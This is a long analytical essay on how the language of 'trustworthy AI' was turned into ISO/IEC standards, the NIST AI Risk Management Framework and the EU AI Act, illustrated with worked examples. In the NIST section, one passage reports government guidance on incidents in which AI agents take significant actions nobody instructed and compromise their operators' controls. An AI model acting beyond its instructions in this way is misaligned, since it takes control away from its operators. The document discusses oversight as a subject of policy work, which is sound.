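Suppose a debt-collection agency buys an AI system that finds debtors' phone numbers and calls them. The contract requires the system to reach 90% of debtors, and the call logs prove that it does. It also makes thousands of calls to people who share a debtor's name but owe nothing.

The system verifiably meets the agency's expectations, but whether it is trustworthy depends on who counts as a stakeholder. TR 24028 defines a stakeholder broadly, as any person, group or organisation that can affect a decision or activity, be affected by it, or perceive itself to be affected. That includes the people who receive the mistaken calls. They surely expect not to be pursued for a stranger's debt, so on this reading the system is not trustworthy.

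But the definition does not require a system to meet every stakeholder's expectations. It could hardly do so, since the real debtors may expect never to hear from the agency. ISO gives no rule for ranking conflicting expectations or discarding unreasonable ones. Verification causes a further difficulty because it means confirming that a product fulfils *specified* requirements. In practice the buyer and seller write the specification, and the people with the unlucky names have no part in it. ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42/WG 3's *What is Trustworthiness characteristics matrix?* reproduces a note from the terminology standard ISO/IEC 22989 that verification only gives assurance that a product conforms to its specification.

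The list of characteristics helps somewhat. TS 5723 defines privacy as freedom from intrusion into anyone's private life, so an assessor who applied it would notice the mistaken calls. However, under the notes to the definition of trustworthiness, the choice of characteristics depends on the context, the sector and the product, and the agency or its supplier would usually make that choice. The National Research Council's older definition covers the case better because it required a system to do what people expect "and not something else". ISO's definition has no similar requirement.

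Under a later standard, ISO 22373 (ISO, 2025), organisations in a supply chain record expectations and capabilities in a "trustworthiness profile". A buyer can then see whether the two match, but people outside the supply chain still depend on one of the companies to record their expectations for them.

### Which characteristics acquired measures

*Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Artificial intelligence concepts and terminology* (ISO/IEC 22989, 2022) appeared in the same month as TS 5723 and supplies the terms for other AI standards. Under trustworthiness it covers robustness, reliability, resilience, controllability, explainability, predictability, transparency, and bias and fairness. Fairness and explainability entered ISO's vocabulary for AI while they were still missing from its list for IT in general.

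The introduction to ISO/IEC 22989 says that shared concepts allow buyers to compare products on properties such as robustness and safety, but a definition alone is not enough for that. The standard defines robustness as maintaining performance "under any circumstances", which no finite test could verify. TS 5723 changed "any" to "a variety of". A laboratory can test for this, but a supplier could meet the definition by testing a product under only a few mild disturbances.

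WG 3 made its matrix to track the characteristics while ISO/IEC 42001 was still a draft. Each cell records whether a document defines a term, gives guidance on it or contains controls, meaning measures that reduce a risk. No characteristic is marked as having a defined control. Only "risk" is marked as having normative content, the kind that can bind a user. The page was a working draft with many question marks and empty rows, so it is weak evidence of what the group eventually achieved. Still, it suggests that the most developed item on the list in 2022 was risk, which ISO had taken from its general standard on risk management.

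Work on measuring robustness has since advanced the furthest. ISO/IEC (2021), Technical Report 24029-1, describes statistical metrics for neural networks, the layered models behind most modern AI. ISO/IEC (2023), the second part of the series, covers formal methods, which aim to prove mathematically that a network maintains its performance as conditions vary. A draft third part adds statistical methods that explore a wider range of conditions. These documents help engineers measure robustness, but engineers still have to decide which disturbances matter for the product and how much loss of accuracy to tolerate.

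Other properties have less supporting work. The matrix from ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42/WG 3 lists a specification on assessing how well a model classifies, which provides some measures of accuracy. It also lists a report and a further project on bias. Work was also under way on approaches to explainability, a taxonomy of transparency, and controllability (TS 8200). For accountability, availability and resilience, WG 3 recorded only definitions, although general IT standards may well include measures for them.

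ISO/IEC 25059, published in 2023, treats the same properties from a software engineering perspective. According to iTeh's *ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42/WG 3*, a catalogue page, it is a quality model that gives consistent terms for specifying, measuring and evaluating the quality of AI systems. It extends SQuaRE, an older family of software quality standards that puts models and measurements in separate documents. TR 24028 had explained why an extension might be necessary. SQuaRE was designed for software that follows explicit logic and stores structured data, and its data quality model did not cover bias in training data.

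In ISO/IEC 25059, robustness is part of reliability, whereas TS 5723 lists the two separately. A company that works through ISO/IEC 25059 will have robustness on its checklist but will still need to choose a metric. The European Defence Agency's own list of trustworthiness properties takes its definition of robustness from ISO/IEC 22989 and adds metrics such as delays, errors and deviations.

No revision in 2025 or 2026 has replaced the definition. TR 24028, ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Overview of trustworthiness in artificial intelligence* (2020), is still in its first edition. ISO/IEC closed a review of TS 5723 on 3 December 2025, and the 2022 edition is still in force. The terminology standard is changing more. An amendment on generative AI, ISO/IEC's *Information technology* (2025), had finished its enquiry stage by November 2025 but had not been published.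 DIN's *Information technology*, a project page of the German standards body, says a second amendment began in October 2025.

### What ISO/IEC 42001 requires

ISO/IEC 42001 is the standard organisations can be certified against. Its requirements are in clauses 4 to 10. India has again adopted the text unchanged, as the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Information Technology — Artificial Intelligence — Management System* (2024). Europe has adopted it too, and *Information technology* (2026), from the Slovenian standards body SIST, records national publication in May 2026. However, the EU did not choose the standard to support the AI Act.

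| Clause | What the organisation has to do |
|---|---|
| 4. Context | Determine its role (such as provider or customer), the interested parties, and which of their requirements it will address; set the scope of the management system |
| 5. Leadership | Adopt an AI policy and assign responsibilities |
| 6. Planning | Set criteria for acceptable risk; define processes for risk assessment, risk treatment and impact assessment; set objectives, measurable "if practicable" |
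| 7. Support | Provide resources, competent staff, internal communication and controlled documents |
| 8. Operation | Carry out the assessments and treatments at planned intervals and when significant changes occur; control what suppliers provide |
| 9. Performance evaluation | Decide what to monitor and how; run internal audits and management reviews |
| 10. Improvement | Correct nonconformities, deal with their causes, and keep improving the management system |

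Four annexes follow. *Bridging AI Risk Frameworks* (Dhiman, 2026) counts 38 controls in Annex A, ranging from keeping event logs while a system is in use to documenting where data came from. Each control contains the word "shall", but an organisation can exclude a control if it documents a reason. It must compare its own controls with the list and write a "statement of applicability" that justifies what it includes and what it leaves out.

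Annex B gives guidance on every control, using "should" instead of "shall", and organisations need not explain departures from it. Annex C lists possible objectives and sources of risk, and Annex D covers use in different sectors.

The word "trustworthiness" appears in the introduction and in the guidance of Annex B. Clauses 4 to 10 and the controls of Annex A do not contain it, "fairness" or "robustness". The controls use "responsible" as the adjective for good AI. Most of the clauses come from the structure ISO prescribes for all management system standards, as their titles show.

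The requirement most specific to AI is the impact assessment. The organisation has to determine what a system's deployment, intended use and foreseeable misuse could do to individuals, groups and societies, and consider the results in its risk assessment. The debt-collection agency's supplier could not conform if it ignored the people who receive mistaken calls. Annex B suggests areas to examine, including fairness, accountability, transparency and explainability, security and privacy, safety and health, accessibility and human rights. These clearly overlap with the EU's key requirements, but they come after the phrase "can include", so an organisation may look at other areas instead. Impact assessment is also older than AI policy, and the Bureau of Indian Standards text mentions information security, safety and environmental management as fields that already practise it.

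### Robustness, worked through the standard

A company that sells software to transcribe emergency calls for dispatchers might want a certificate. Callers often stand beside a busy road, and traffic noise may cause the software to get an address wrong.

| Step | What the company must do | What it may decide |
|---|---|---|
| Interested parties (4.2) | Identify them and their relevant requirements | Which of those requirements the management system will address |
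| Risk criteria (6.1.1) | Distinguish acceptable from unacceptable risks | How many wrong addresses are acceptable |
| Impact assessment (6.1.4) | Determine and document possible consequences for callers and others | How deeply to investigate, and whether to show anyone the result |
| Choice of controls (6.1.3) | Compare its controls with Annex A and justify any exclusion | Whether to use the control on verification and validation or design another |
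| Testing (A.6.2.4, if included) | Document the test measures and the criteria for using them | The kinds of noise, the size of the test and the pass mark |
| Residual risk (6.1.3) | Obtain approval from designated managers | Which managers, and how much risk they accept |
| After release (8.3, 9.1, 10.2) | Check that the treatment works, keep evidence and correct nonconformities | What to measure and how often |

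Suppose tests find wrong addresses in 2% of quiet calls and 15% of calls with traffic noise. Annex B recommends that the company document acceptable error rates and any acceptable factors that explain why a system misses its target, such as background noise in speech recognition. The company should then document how it deals with the poor performance, perhaps with a warning that prompts the dispatcher to ask for the address again. If managers approve the remaining risk, the company can conform to the standard, and so can a competitor that allows errors in only 1% of calls with traffic noise.

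The only guidance on robustness itself is a note that refers readers to TR 24029-1. As a Technical Report, it cannot contain requirements, and it covers neural networks in general rather than emergency calls.

Under ISO/IEC 42001, an auditor cannot reject the 15% for being too high, but can still check the company's processes. The risk assessment process has to produce "consistent, valid and comparable results", and an auditor could reasonably object to one that never considered noise. It would be a nonconformity if the error rate rose above the company's own limit and nobody acted, or if the company had identified a legal limit as a requirement it must meet but had no process for meeting it.

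### Does it matter that the standard certifies a process?

The obvious objection is that people care how an AI system behaves, while a certificate covers how a company is run. Dhiman describes the standard as governing an organisation's processes and leaving unacceptable risk to be defined by context, contract or law. The two transcription companies would hold the same certificate even though one company's system makes fifteen times as many errors in traffic, so a buyer who read the certificate as a statement about the product would be badly misled.

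The drafters chose this design deliberately. In their introduction they cite the many uses of AI, the different sizes and structures of organisations, and the need to balance governance against innovation. They also note that systems that keep learning change their behaviour during use. They claim only that a conforming organisation can produce evidence of its "responsibility and accountability". BSI's *Information technology. Artificial intelligence. Management system* (2023), the British standards body's description, is similarly modest, presenting the standard as a framework for developing products within a larger "AI assurance ecosystem", in which other standards would presumably cover product testing.

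TR 24028 makes the more technical argument that risk management helps in areas, such as AI, that have no recognised measures of quality yet. The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024), the Indian edition of another ISO/IEC Technical Report, notes that engineers often have no complete specification to test a machine-learning system against, that tests cover only part of the possible inputs, and that conditions drift after release. If a model continues to learn, its behaviour moves away from what the engineers tested. A product certificate could be out of date after the next update, while a management system obliges the company to keep checking.

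These are good reasons not to write one error rate into a standard for all AI. They are weaker reasons for relying on process alone, because the company's own tests face the same difficulties as anyone else's, and a well-documented test can still miss the important failures. The sector standards that Bisconti and Galisai recommend could also set limits where measures exist, as with wrong addresses.

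The drafters' reasons also do not explain why an organisation can keep its choices private. ISO/IEC 42001 could have let the organisation set every pass mark and still required it to publish the pass marks and test results. Instead, the organisation makes its necessary controls available to interested parties "as appropriate" and decides who may see the impact assessment. A disclosure rule would have worked for companies of every sector and size, and it would have let an emergency service compare 15% with 1% before signing a contract. It would also have been closer to ISO's definition of trustworthiness, since stakeholders cannot verify that a system meets their expectations without seeing the results.

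## NIST's seven characteristics and the changes of name in the United States, 2020 to 2026

NIST took much of its vocabulary for good AI from Congress, whereas ISO's committees chose their own. In the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020, which took effect on 1 January 2021, Congress gave NIST two years to work with public and private organisations on a voluntary risk management framework for "trustworthy" AI systems.

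In the US Code's *Standards for artificial intelligence* (2020), Congress tells NIST to define the "aspects of trustworthiness" but does not define "trustworthy" itself. It names twelve aspects: explainability, transparency, safety, privacy, security, robustness, fairness, bias, ethics, validation, verification and interpretability. NIST may add others that apply in every sector. The list mixes properties of a system with a fault (bias) and things engineers do (validation and verification). In the same section, Congress allows NIST to support research on safety and robustness, including "control", but control is not among the aspects that NIST had to define.

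A second law followed in August 2022, while NIST was still drafting. Under that law, NIST is to support standards for "safe and trustworthy" AI (US Code, 2022). The law's examples include accuracy and reliability, which are not in the 2020 list.

### From twelve aspects to seven characteristics

In its first draft, of March 2022, NIST sorted the properties into three groups. Accuracy, reliability, robustness and resilience were technical characteristics. Explainability, interpretability, privacy, safety and the management of bias were "socio-technical" characteristics, which depend on people as well as the technology. Fairness, accountability and transparency were guiding principles. In the second draft, of August 2022, NIST dropped the groups and arranged the properties under seven headings, nearly the same as the final ones.

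The final text, NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023), calls every characteristic socio-technical.

| Characteristic, January 2023 | Aspects that Congress named in 2020 | Properties that NIST added |
|---|---|---|
| Valid and reliable | Validation, robustness | Reliability, accuracy |
| Safe | Safety | None |
| Secure and resilient | Security | Resilience |
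| Accountable and transparent | Transparency | Accountability |
| Explainable and interpretable | Explainability, interpretability | None |
| Privacy-enhanced | Privacy | None |
| Fair, with harmful bias managed | Fairness, bias | None |
| No characteristic of its own | Ethics, verification | None |

The seven characteristics include all five properties on NIST's 2016 list for cyber-physical systems. They also include accountability, which was a heading in both the EU guidelines and the OECD principles. NIST took several of its definitions from ISO's TS 5723. The seven characteristics therefore combine the 2016 engineering list, a list by Congress and the policy vocabulary of 2019.

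NIST treats "valid and reliable" as a necessary condition for the rest, and relates "accountable and transparent" to all the others. It warns against addressing the characteristics one at a time, because they conflict. With sparse data, for example, techniques that protect privacy can make a system less accurate. Measurement can show the size of such a conflict, but NIST says it cannot show how to resolve it.

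Some advisers wanted the framework to cover other properties. *Actionable Guidance for High-Consequence AI Risk Management* (2022) proposed measuring how well a system's behaviour matches its designers' goals, how general its abilities are, and how far it could improve itself. NIST made none of these a characteristic, but that is weak evidence that NIST left them out because of the word "trustworthy". If the word could cover fairness, it could surely cover a match with designers' goals, and nobody had an accepted test for any of the three properties in 2022.

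### The Measure function

NIST divides risk management into four functions. An organisation sets policies and responsibilities under Govern, works out the context and possible harms under Map, tests for those harms under Measure, and decides what to do about them under Manage. The functions contain 72 subcategories, each describing an outcome. Seven of them, numbered Measure 2.5 to 2.11, cover the characteristics one by one. Another, in Govern, describes the organisation building the characteristics into its policies.

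Most of the others cover topics like staff training, inventories of systems, outside suppliers and responses to incidents. They would fit almost any framework for managing technological risk, and NIST adapted its definition of risk from ISO 31000, the general standard for risk management.

The seven subcategories also differ in how much they require. For "valid and reliable" and for "safe", the organisation has to demonstrate that the system has the property. For security and resilience, and for fairness and bias, it only has to evaluate them and document the results. For privacy, and for transparency and accountability, it has to examine and document the risks. A company that evaluated and documented a serious bias would achieve the outcome in Measure 2.11, although other subcategories call for a response to the risk. An organisation may also decide not to measure a characteristic if it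 documents that decision.

Measure 2.9, on explainability and interpretability, is the best evidence that the vocabulary shaped the framework. NIST's 2016 list included neither property. Congress named both in 2020, NIST made them a characteristic, and the framework now has the organisation explain its model and interpret the output in context. The link from list to procedure is fairly clear, though the procedure does not test whether an explanation is correct. NIST also added fairness, accountability and transparency to the Measure function after reclassifying them from guiding principles to characteristics.

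But some subcategories cover subjects that are not among the seven characteristics, such as environmental impact (Measure 2.12) and human oversight. Under Map 3.5, the organisation defines and assesses its oversight processes. Under Manage 2.4, it assigns responsibility for overriding or deactivating a system whose behaviour is inconsistent with its intended use. NIST could evidently include a practice without tying it to one of the seven.

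### The safety subcategory, step by step

NIST takes its definition of safety from TS 5723, and that definition applies only "under defined conditions". In the subcategory Measure 2.6, NIST turns the definition into several outcomes. The Playbook, an online companion to the framework, lists suggested actions for each subcategory.

Suppose a water utility uses an AI system to set the chlorine dose at a treatment plant. The middle column below covers the actions in the *Measure* part of NIST's Playbook, and the last column gives evidence the utility could keep.

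| Outcome in Measure 2.6 | Suggested actions in the Playbook | Evidence at the water utility |
|---|---|---|
| The organisation regularly evaluates the system for safety risks | Use test data and simulations before testing in production; track several measures of quality and error; stress-test under likely conditions and beyond known limits, with experts in the field; recreate the conditions of past incidents and near misses; apply "chaos engineering" | Results from replaying a storm that muddied the river, and from switching off sensors on purpose |
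| The system is demonstrably safe, and its residual risk is within the organisation's tolerance | Keep comparing results from tests and monitoring with the tolerance | A written limit on dosing errors, with the measured error rate beside it |
| The system can fail safely, above all beyond the limits of its knowledge | Document the conditions in which it has failed safely, and widen that range over time | A log of the system switching to a fixed dose and alerting an operator after an unfamiliar reading |
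| Safety metrics reflect reliability, robustness, real-time monitoring and response times | Monitor performance in real time; collect statistics on out-of-range performance, downtime and injuries; write, practise and time the plans for responding to incidents | Alarm records, and the minutes an operator needed to take over |

The Playbook then refers readers to the Manage function for the treatment of safety risks.

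These suggestions are much more specific than the heading "safe", and an auditor could check most of them. However, they come largely from software operations. Chaos engineering means deliberately breaking parts of a system to see how the rest responds, and NIST cites Netflix and IBM for it. Incident drills and fail-safe design are older. The phrase about residual risk comes from risk management, and a 2022 draft of the subcategory did not contain it.

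The five questions NIST adds, which an organisation can answer in its documentation, do come from the literature on trustworthy AI. They include whether independent third parties can audit the system and whether outsiders can report vulnerabilities or biases. These two match questions in the EU's ALTAI list, which puts them under accountability rather than safety.

The utility still needs a limit for dosing errors, and NIST does not supply one. It tells organisations to follow existing rules on acceptable risk, and to define a "reasonable" tolerance where no rules exist. The utility can start from drinking-water law, but a company with a new kind of product, such as an AI companion for lonely teenagers, may have no such law. It would then demonstrate safety against a limit it had set itself, as the transcription company could under ISO/IEC 42001.

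### What a voluntary framework can and cannot require

NIST writes its subcategories as outcomes in the present tense, without "shall". It says the Playbook is "neither a checklist nor set of steps" to follow in full, and that users may borrow as many or as few suggestions as they like. Dhiman notes that nobody can be certified against the framework. Congress barred NIST from using the framework to require specific information or communications products.

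The most forceful sentence in the framework applies to systems with unacceptable risks, for example where severe harm is occurring or "catastrophic risks are present". Development and deployment of these systems "should cease in a safe manner" until the organisation can manage the risks sufficiently. UC Berkeley supported the equivalent passage in its comments on the second draft, but noted that NIST did not prescribe a risk tolerance. The sentence is stronger than anything in ISO/IEC 42001 about a particular product, but the developer decides whether its own system's risks are unacceptable, and NIST has no power to overrule that decision.

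A law or contract can make the framework binding, as it can a standard. If the water utility's contract required its supplier to achieve Measure 2.6, a supplier that never tested for failure would be in breach. The contract would also have to specify whose risk tolerance applies, since the utility's and the supplier's might be very different. According to Dhiman, US agencies and purchasing departments increasingly treat the framework as an expected baseline, and some state laws have rewarded its use. Such contracts and laws could just as easily have cited a framework for "safe" or "responsible" AI.

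### The Generative AI Profile

On 26 July 2024 NIST published a supplement on generative AI, meaning systems that produce text, images or other content. Dhiman counts twelve risk areas in it and more than 200 suggested actions, which NIST attached to the existing subcategories. In an example from the AI Alliance, an industry group, a table under Measure 2.10 lists the actions on privacy risks.

NIST kept the seven characteristics and linked each new risk to one or more of them, though some of the links are much looser than others.

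| Risk area | Closest characteristic | Where the fit is poor |
|---|---|---|
| Information or capabilities for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons | Safe | A more accurate answer does more harm |
| Confabulation (false output stated with confidence) | Valid and reliable | Fits well |
| Dangerous, violent or hateful content | Safe | The output may be exactly what the user wanted |
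| Data privacy | Privacy-enhanced | Fits well |
| Environmental impacts | None | A trustworthy system can use a great deal of energy |
| Harmful bias or homogenisation | Fair, with harmful bias managed | Many users receiving similar output is a separate problem from bias |
| Human-AI configuration, such as relying on a system too much | None | The problem is partly in the user's behaviour |
| Information integrity, including disinformation | Valid and reliable | A convincing forgery can be a technical success |
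| Information security | Secure and resilient | Covers attacks on a model better than attacks carried out with its help |
| Intellectual property | None | The harm is to the owners of other people's work |
| Obscene, degrading or abusive content | Safe | The victim is often someone outside the transaction |
| Value chain and component integration | Accountable and transparent | The fault may lie in another company's data or model |

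Most of NIST's characteristics describe how well a system performs for the people who rely on it. Many risks of generative AI fit them poorly because those risks arise when a system works well for someone with bad intentions. A model that reliably gives correct instructions for making a nerve agent is valid and reliable, and it could also be explainable and protect its user's privacy.

NIST can reply that such a model is unsafe because it endangers human life, and that NIST's description of resilience mentions "abuse or misuse" of a model. The first reply holds only if someone counts malicious users among the "defined conditions" in ISO's definition of safety. An engineer who tested the model only in its intended use could overlook them. The profile's separate heading for weapons makes that mistake much less likely, so in this case naming the risk guides engineers better than naming the characteristic.

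In February 2024 the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, had asked NIST to recommend incident response plans, and thresholds for using them, for three dangerous capabilities: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and model autonomy (IAPS, 2024). The profile's twelve headings cover the first two, but model autonomy has no heading of its own.

### The AI Safety Institute changes its name

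Since June 2025 the US government has changed its vocabulary for AI three times. These changes are useful natural experiments because each left much besides the wording in place.

NIST housed an AI Safety Institute, which tested advanced models and published guidance. In June 2025 the Commerce Department renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The institute had never had the power to make binding rules, so the renaming could not repeal any, but it left open whether the centre's guidance would also move away from safety.

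The centre's later publications suggest that it still works on subjects central to AI safety. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), which the centre wrote with the two security agencies, gives voluntary advice on incidents in which AI agents take significant actions that nobody told them to take and that compromise their operators' controls. The centre has also asked for comments on a draft, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), on uplift, the additional ability people gain from using a model.

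The renaming may still have had an effect, since the centre might have published more, or sooner, under its old name. AI agents had also become far more capable by 2026, and the three agencies attribute the need for new practices to the agents' autonomy and hacking skills. Those would have been good reasons to write the guidance under either name.

### The order to remove terms from the framework

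The White House's AI Action Plan of 23 July 2025 went further, because it called for changes to the framework's text. According to NIST's notice on the online edition of the framework, *Executive Summary* (2023), the plan directed the agency to eliminate references to misinformation, "Diversity, Equity, and Inclusion" and climate change.

Two of those terms, "misinformation" and "climate change", do not appear in the 2023 framework, although it often mentions the environment and the planet. The Generative AI Profile does discuss misinformation, under information integrity. "Diversity, equity, inclusion" appears twice in the framework, in the heading of the category Govern 3 and in an appendix that describes the kinds of experts who help design AI systems.

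A literal edit would therefore change very little, but deleting all of Govern 3 because of a phrase in its heading would change what the framework recommends. The category has two subcategories. The first has a diverse team inform decisions about risk. The second, Govern 3.2, has the organisation define who is responsible for overseeing AI systems, which has nothing to do with the diversity of the workforce. Deleting the category would remove this provision on human oversight too, though NIST could easily avoid that by moving the subcategory.

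NIST could also read the instruction broadly and remove the characteristic "fair, with harmful bias managed", along with Measure 2.11. That would conflict with the 2020 Act, which requires the framework to establish definitions for fairness and bias and which the plan cannot override.

The framework's provisions have not changed so far. As of August 2026, NIST described the revised version as "in progress" and said it would update the Playbook afterwards. In July 2026, a year after the order, NIST still said in the online edition that a diverse team helps bring problems to light, and still recommended demographically diverse teams in the Playbook. NIST had set a 2028 deadline for a formal review of the framework, but it has given no date for this revision.

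The supporting material has changed slightly. In January 2025, NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework* web page directed visitors to a State Department guide on AI and human rights (NIST, 2025). By mid-2026, the page no longer mentioned the guide, but it did announce a concept note of 7 April 2026 for a profile on "Trustworthy AI in Critical Infrastructure". "Trustworthy" was not among the terms that the White House wanted removed, and it is still in the law that created the framework.

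### "Super Intelligence"

On 29 September 2026 President Trump signed an order telling the executive branch to say "Super Intelligence" and "SI" instead of "artificial intelligence" and "AI". Giella (2026) explains in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* that superintelligence ordinarily means a hypothetical intellect beyond human abilities. The order applies the term to all AI, even a bank's fraud filter.

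Dickey writes in *AI by any other name*, an analysis for a privacy professionals' association, that existing legal definitions stay the same for now. Inside the Suits' *The government stops saying AI* (2026) adds that the order defines Super Intelligence by reference to the legal definition of artificial intelligence, and that agencies need not change documents they have already issued. The order is therefore close to an ideal test of the effect of vocabulary, because it changes the name but keeps the legal definition.

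NIST quickly began using the new term in its publications. By the day after the order, it had retitled its main page on AI *Super intelligence* (2017), though the page still lists the "AI Risk Management Framework" under its old name. More than 400 people attended a NIST workshop on managing AI incidents in May 2026, four months before the government adopted the term, so the term could not have influenced them. NIST published its report on the workshop in November as *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026).

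A week after the workshop report, NIST (2026) issued a draft "SI report" on attacks against machine-learning systems, with a new index of attacks on agents. The index is a substantive addition, but the spread of agents explains it well enough without the word "super", which gives no reason to classify agents' weaknesses.

Outside NIST, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC, 2026) uses the new term in a framework for examiners who assess how banks use AI. The framework's sixteen components include model risk, data governance, privacy, outside suppliers, cybersecurity, testing and internal audit. Bank examiners were checking most of these long before the order, and none of the component headings contains the word "trustworthy".

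Giella reports that some agencies were still writing "AI" in early December. The most likely harm from the new term is confusion about which systems the rules cover. A small bank might understandably assume that rules on "SI" apply only to the most advanced models, when by law they also apply to its credit-scoring software.

The term itself could have legal consequences. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’* that the order gave the President's science adviser 60 days, until 28 November, to draft a legal definition. If Congress enacted a narrower or broader definition than the existing one and applied it to existing laws, it would change which systems those laws cover. Those laws include the 2020 Act, so the range of systems for which NIST has to write a framework would also change.

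## From guidelines to the EU AI Act, 2020 to 2024

The European Commission was not planning a new law on AI when it set up its expert group in 2018. According to Smuha's *Introductory Note to Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. & Council*, it changed course because the expert group had pointed out gaps in existing law, civil society organisations were demanding mandatory rules, and some companies wanted legal certainty. The Commission published a White Paper in February 2020 and a proposal for the law in April 2021. The Council, which represents the member states' governments, and the European Parliament then drew up amendments, and the three institutions reached a compromise in December 2023.

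The AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) has since amended some of its provisions and deadlines.

### The White Paper and the proposal

The White Paper described lack of trust as "a main factor holding back a broader uptake of AI", as quoted in *Trustworthy artificial intelligence and the European Union AI act* (Laux, Wachter and Mittelstadt, 2023). The Commission wanted to create an "ecosystem of trust" to give citizens the confidence to use the technology. The expert group had made the same commercial argument in 2018.

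In the White Paper, the Commission welcomed the seven key requirements and noted that existing law already reflected some of them. It found that the law in many sectors did not specifically cover transparency, traceability and human oversight. For high-risk AI, it suggested binding requirements on training data, record-keeping, information for users, human oversight, and robustness and accuracy, with extra rules for remote biometric identification. Two of the seven key requirements, accountability and societal and environmental well-being, had no counterpart on this list.

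The 2021 proposal turned the White Paper's list into Articles 10 to 15, in almost the same order. The Commission put Article 9 before them, on risk management, which was neither on that list nor one of the key requirements.

### Where each key requirement went

| Key requirement, 2019 | White Paper, 2020 | Where the Act deals with it | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human agency and oversight | Human oversight | Article 14 | Became a duty to design systems so that people can oversee them |
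| Technical robustness and safety | Robustness and accuracy | Article 15; Article 9 for safety | Fallback plans and resistance to attack are still there; safety moved to risk management |
| Privacy and data governance | Training data | Article 10 | Data quality became a duty; privacy stayed mostly under data protection law |
| Transparency | Record-keeping; information for users | Articles 12 and 13; Article 50 for chatbots and synthetic content | Traceability became automatic logs; most information goes to the organisation using the system |
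| Diversity, non-discrimination and fairness | Training data | Mostly Article 10 | Became mainly a check of data sets for bias |
| Societal and environmental well-being | None | Mostly Article 95 | Left largely to voluntary codes of conduct |
| Accountability | None | Articles 11, 17 and others | Split into documentation, management duties and conformity checks |

Human oversight is the clearest case of a heading in the guidelines that became law. Under Article 14, a provider must design a high-risk system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, stay aware that they may rely on it too much, override its output and stop it. ALTAI, the expert group's self-assessment list of July 2020, had already covered both excessive reliance and a stop button. A duty to guard against excessive reliance is hard to find in older product law, unlike a requirement for a stop button. The guidelines'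 distinction between humans "in the loop", "on the loop" and "in command" does not appear in Article 14.

Among the headings that became binding, fairness lost the most content. The expert group had included accessibility and stakeholder participation under it. Accessibility became a short clause in Article 16 that refers to other EU laws, and stakeholder participation went into the voluntary codes. Article 10 deals with bias in data, but unfairness can also arise after training, for example when a bank sets a cut-off score that excludes most applicants from one district.

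The environment received even less. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu, Article 95 has authorities encourage voluntary codes on assessing and minimising AI's environmental impact. It also lists the 2019 ethics guidelines as possible material for the codes. The Commission has also asked for standards on energy use, but *Energy and resource efficiency*, a page from the German network regulator Bundesnetzagentur, reports that the standards bodies have not delivered them.

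The Parliament had wanted to go further, and its amendments of June 2023 included an article of general principles for all AI systems. The article used six of the seven headings, leaving out accountability, and would have required companies to make their "best efforts" to follow the principles. The negotiators dropped it and instead described all seven principles as non-binding in a recital, one of the numbered paragraphs that explain a law's reasons. Mantelero (2025) criticises the Act for relying mainly on risk rather than on principles designed for AI. However, it would have been hard for companies to know when they had made their best efforts at "societal well-being", and for regulators to prove that they had not.

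### What came from product-safety law

Smuha describes the Act as "product safety legislation at heart", because it treats AI systems as products that manufacturers must make safe before selling them. Existing product law also helps decide which systems are high-risk. Under Article 6, as reproduced in *Chapter III* by the law firm Hannes Snellman, an AI system is high-risk if it is a product, or a safety component of a product, that must already pass an outside check under certain EU laws. Those laws cover products such as toys, cars and medical devices. A separate list, Annex III, adds uses such as hiring, detecting cheating in exams and predicting crime.

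Schuett's *Risk Management in the Artificial Intelligence Act* calls Article 9 the key provision on risk management. The text as amended in July 2026, reproduced in the European Commission's *Article 9*, sets out a process that runs throughout a system's life. The provider identifies known and reasonably foreseeable risks, evaluates them under intended use and foreseeable misuse, takes account of risks that appear after release, and adopts measures against them. It should first try to remove or reduce risks through design, then control those it cannot eliminate, and also provide information and, where appropriate, training. Machine-safety engineers have long used much the same order.

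Fraser and Bello y Villarino (2023) found in *Acceptable Risks in Europe's Proposed AI Act* that the 2021 version of the clause on acceptable risk closely followed the EU's medical devices regulation. Article 17, on quality management, also borrows from that regulation. Its first item, a "strategy for regulatory compliance" that covers conformity assessment and the management of modifications, is almost identical in the two laws. Its last item, an "accountability framework" that sets out the responsibilities of managers and staff, made accountability, the seventh key requirement, part of a quality management system.

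Conformity assessment and CE marking also come from product law. The provider, or in some cases an independent "notified body", checks the system against the requirements. The provider then signs a declaration and applies the CE mark, which also appears on toys and electrical goods. Ho and Caals (2024), in *How the EU AI Act Seeks to Establish an Epistemic Environment*, treat certification and the mark as "proxies" of trustworthiness, which spare users from investigating every system themselves. The mark would spare users that work even if the EU had called its goal "safe AI" rather than "trustworthy AI".

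Article 9 of the Act extended the product-safety model to cover risks to fundamental rights. Medical device engineers are used to estimating the likelihood and severity of an injury, but an engineer now also has to estimate how severe it is when a system wrongly rejects someone for a job. The expert group had tied its principles to the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, so its work is a plausible source for this addition, although the Charter binds EU legislators anyway.

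### From guideline to duty: a CV-screening system

Suppose a company sells software that ranks applicants for office jobs, and has trained it on ten years of an employer's hiring decisions. The software is high-risk because Annex III covers filtering job applications. In a test on equally qualified candidates, it shortlists 20% of the men and 12% of the women.

The 2019 guidelines advised developers to avoid unfair bias and to remove discriminatory bias while collecting data "where possible". Article 10 of the AI Act turns this advice into duties. Data sets "shall be relevant, sufficiently representative" and, to the best extent possible, free of errors and complete, according to *CEN–CENELEC JTC21 and the EU AI Act Article 10 (Data)* (Davenport, 2025), slides by the convenor of a European standards working group. Companies must also examine the data for biases likely to lead to unlawful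 discrimination, and take appropriate measures to detect, prevent and mitigate them.

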